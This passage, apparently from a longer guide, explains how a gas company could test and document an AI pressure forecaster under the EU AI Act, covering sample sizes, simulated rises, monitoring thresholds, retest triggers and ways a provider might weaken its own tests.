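The 15-minute limit is based on how fast pressure can rise in the gas network. The pressure reaches 4.3 bar on a calm day and can rise by 0.03 bar a minute. After 15 minutes without data it could be 4.75 bar, and after the five more minutes the regulator needs to stop the rise, it could be 4.9 bar, which is 0.1 bar below 5 bar. If the last reading was above 4.3 bar, that margin could disappear, so the system must switch at once.

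The same limit applies to the new power station. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing gas, the gas stays in the pipes and the pressure rises. If the system switches in time in all 59 simulated cases, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the system would switch late in at most 5 percent of such cases.

Prediction intervals with a true coverage of 90 percent would cover 180 of the 200 days on average, but will sometimes cover fewer by chance. With a pass mark of 172 days, they pass about 97 percent of the time, while intervals with a true coverage of 80 percent pass about 2 percent of the time. The width limit comes from the 0.3 bar tolerance, because an interval that extends more than 0.3 bar either side of the forecast cannot separate a safe pressure from a dangerous one.

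The company accepts one unnecessary cut a year because its crews can relight the affected burners. Three years without an unnecessary cut show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one a year. The monitor's five-minute limit is the response time the company assumed when it set the monitor to act at 4.8 bar.

The plan excludes deliberate attacks, which need a separate search for the most harmful input. It also excludes simultaneous faults in unrelated sensors. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that auditors document and justify such exclusions. If maintenance records show that several sensors often fail together, the company can no longer justify excluding simultaneous faults.

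### How many pressure rises to test

By the formula for failure-free trials, the 1 percent claim requires 299 independent rises without a miss. If the company allows one miss, it needs more rises. With a true miss rate of 1 percent, the probability of at most one miss in n rises is

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

which falls below 5 percent at n = 473. Both tests therefore support the 1 percent claim with 95 percent confidence, but a good forecaster is more likely to pass the longer one.

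| Rises tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% | With 0.5% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A forecaster that misses only one rise in 1,000 would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time, so the company chooses the test with 473 rises. It has to choose before testing starts. If it planned for 299 rises and extended the test to 473 after seeing one miss, a forecaster with a miss rate of 1 percent would pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

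The test needs a much larger sample when the forecaster is only slightly better than the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing AI systems such as obstacle detectors for trains, gives a sample-size formula for a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate. For a true miss rate of 0.5 percent, a limit of 1 percent and an 80 percent chance of passing, the test needs about 2,000 rises.

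All these numbers refer to independent episodes, not windows. Windows from the same rise share the same cause, weather and sensor condition, so a forecaster that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. If the gas company cuts one window for each minute, five one-hour rises provide 300 windows, which would be enough for the shortest test if they were independent. But the company has observed only five trials, and five successes show with 95 percent confidence only that the miss rate is below 45 percent.

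Even separate rises may not be independent. If three occur on successive nights of the same cold spell, the company should count them as one unless it can show they had different causes.

### What to do when real rises are scarce

At two rises a year, recording 299 would take about 150 years. A company with ten years of records has about 20 rises, and even if the forecaster catches them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is 14 percent.

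The company can simulate more rises with a mathematical model of its pipes, valves and customers. For each rise, the software randomly selects a cause, an hour, a season, a starting pressure and a rate of increase, matching the frequencies in the company's records. The forecaster then receives the simulated sensor readings, with faults added to the readings for one rise in 20.

The result depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real rises, so the company should recreate the 20 recorded rises in it and compare the forecaster's errors on the real and simulated versions. It must not use these 20 rises to train the forecaster or adjust the simulator. If the errors are clearly larger on the real rises, success on simulated ones is weak evidence that the forecaster will work in practice. The test report should list the two results separately, for example no misses in 20 real rises and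 one in 473 simulated rises, because the 1 percent claim depends on the simulation.

Operators of similar networks could also pool their records. Fifteen operators with 20 rises each would have 300 in total, enough for the shortest test. However, the test would measure average performance across the 15 networks, and a forecaster that works well in 14 of them may fail in the other.

Alternatively, the company can set a less strict limit and rely on the independent monitor for protection. If the forecaster is allowed to miss 10 percent of rises, the monitor has to act about once in five years, and 29 rises without a miss are enough to support the claim. Fifteen years of records would supply that many rises. This is probably the most realistic option for a single network, as long as the monitor can provide the necessary protection on its own.

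### Where the results go

For a stuck sensor, the instructions for use could state that the system missed at most one of 93 simulated rises for each sensor, and that the company did not test faults in several unrelated sensors. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also describe necessary maintenance and how often to carry it out. If 0.2 bar is the largest drift in six months, an operator that inspects its sensors only once a year cannot rely on the drift test result.

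The derivation of the 0.3 bar tolerance belongs in the technical documentation, as part of the explanation of why the metrics suit the system. If the company lists its yearly retraining there as a planned change under point 2(f) of Annex IV, the test reports must cover that change too.

The monitoring plan uses the same figures to set alarm thresholds. With the filter in place, an increase in the clean error from 0.015 to about 0.0165 bar squared would bring missed rises to the permitted 1 percent. The company can compare the average error over a full year with this threshold, since errors may be higher in winter. It can also track the coverage of the prediction intervals, the drift found at inspections and how often the monitor intervenes.

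Even if the true miss rate is exactly 1 percent, the chance of missing at least one of the first ten rises in operation is almost 10 percent. The chance of missing two or more is 0.4 percent. One miss should therefore lead to an investigation and a repeat of the relevant tests, while missing two of the ten would be strong evidence that the original claim is wrong.

### What triggers a retest

The company should repeat the affected tests when:

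- it retrains the model, even if the clean error stays the same
- it changes the filter, the type or position of a sensor, or the regulator
- a large customer joins or leaves the network
- an inspection finds a fault more severe than those tested, such as a drift of 0.25 bar
- the system misses a rise or crosses a monitoring threshold

Which tests are affected depends on the change. A slower regulator invalidates the 15-minute limit and the monitor's setting but not the coverage of the prediction intervals. If the company retrains the model, it needs new fault tests but can keep its results for the monitor.

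A retest does not always mean a new conformity assessment. Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, requires one. Replacing a worn sensor with an identical one would be unlikely to qualify, though the company should still check that it works.

### How a provider could pass on paper

The gas company assesses its own system, so a weak test plan may go unnoticed until an accident or an inspection by the authorities. The easiest way to weaken a test is to choose mild faults. Suppose a frozen sensor raises the error from 0.015 to 0.150 bar squared if it is still stuck when the model makes its forecast, but has no effect if it recovers earlier. If the sensor is still stuck in only 5 percent of the test cases, the average error is 0.95 × 0.015 + 0.05 × 0.150 = 0.022, and the forecaster passes. The plan prevents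 this by keeping each sensor frozen until the end of the window. It also takes the size of the drift from maintenance records, so a reviewer can check the test value against them.

Averaging across sensors can have the same effect. If 19 sensors have a degradation ratio of 1.1 and the sensor nearest the critical point has a ratio of 9, the average fault-time error is also about 0.022, but the error for that sensor is 0.135, four times the limit. Because the plan sets a pass mark for each sensor, the company would have to install a second sensor at the critical point or find another solution.

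A provider can also choose test scenarios that its system handles well. In Wiesbrock's example, a system recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. With the proportions that Wiesbrock assumes for Germany, the correct figure is 90.7 percent. In the gas network, testing too many slow rises on mild afternoons could inflate the score in the same way. The plan therefore samples rises at random in the proportions found in the records.

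A weakness in a small group can go unnoticed even in a representative sample. If very cold nights account for 5 percent of the rises and the forecaster misses 15 percent of those, these misses add only 0.75 percentage points to the overall miss rate. Wiesbrock recommends testing such groups separately when the requirement must hold for each one. The gas company would need another 299 rises from very cold nights to test a 1 percent limit on misses for those nights.

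Setting the threshold after seeing the results would break Article 9(8), but this is hard to detect if nobody outside the development team saw the original plan. The company can give an independent reviewer a dated copy of the plan before the final test. The reviewer can also hold the final test data and release them only once the model is finished. The requirements proposed by Owotogbe and colleagues include independent review, with sufficient access and no conflicts of interest.

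A threshold can also be too weak from the start. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which deals with generative AI, proposes a rule against this:

required level = the higher of (minimum level) and (claimed level − tolerated loss)

Suppose the gas company claims that its system catches 97 percent of disturbed rises, with a tolerated loss of 5 percentage points. The limit would then be 92 percent, but a minimum of 95 percent would override it. Under the proposal, the minimum comes from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. The gas company has no such standard yet, so it must derive the minimum from the possible harm, and the reviewer must check that calculation.

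Finally, a provider can repeat a test until a forecaster passes. A forecaster with a miss rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing, but if the provider trains ten such versions and tests each on new rises, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. The test report should therefore list every attempt, including failures, and the plan should limit the number of attempts.

### Alternatives to the card

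*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers three open-source templates, for data, models and applications. The templates cover more of the technical documentation the AI Act requires than the card does, because the application template describes the deployed system. Lucaj and colleagues tried that template on a system that monitors construction-site safety. They also recommend leaving each completed version of a document unchanged, so that a company can later reconstruct what it knew at the time. The templates are not specific to industrial time series, so a gas company would still need a protocol for injecting sensor faults.

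*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's duties into 11 groups and assigns checks to each. For robustness, these include stress tests, drift detection, backup components and handover to a human operator. The list can help find gaps in a test plan, but it sets no numerical limits. A company can pass several of the checks just by carrying out a test or installing a mechanism, so a forecasting model with poor results could still meet them.

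The work by Owotogbe and colleagues is the broadest of these alternatives. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81 percent of the ratings were favourable. Participants' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components, which would apply if the gas company bought its model or weather forecasts from a supplier. But only about 8 percent of the people invited responded, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit.

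A gas company could use the card for its neural network, the TechOps application template for the rest of the system and the audit requirements to review the result. The company would still have to set the 0.3 bar tolerance and the limit of one missed rise in 50 years itself, because they depend on its own pipes, customers and judgement of acceptable risk.
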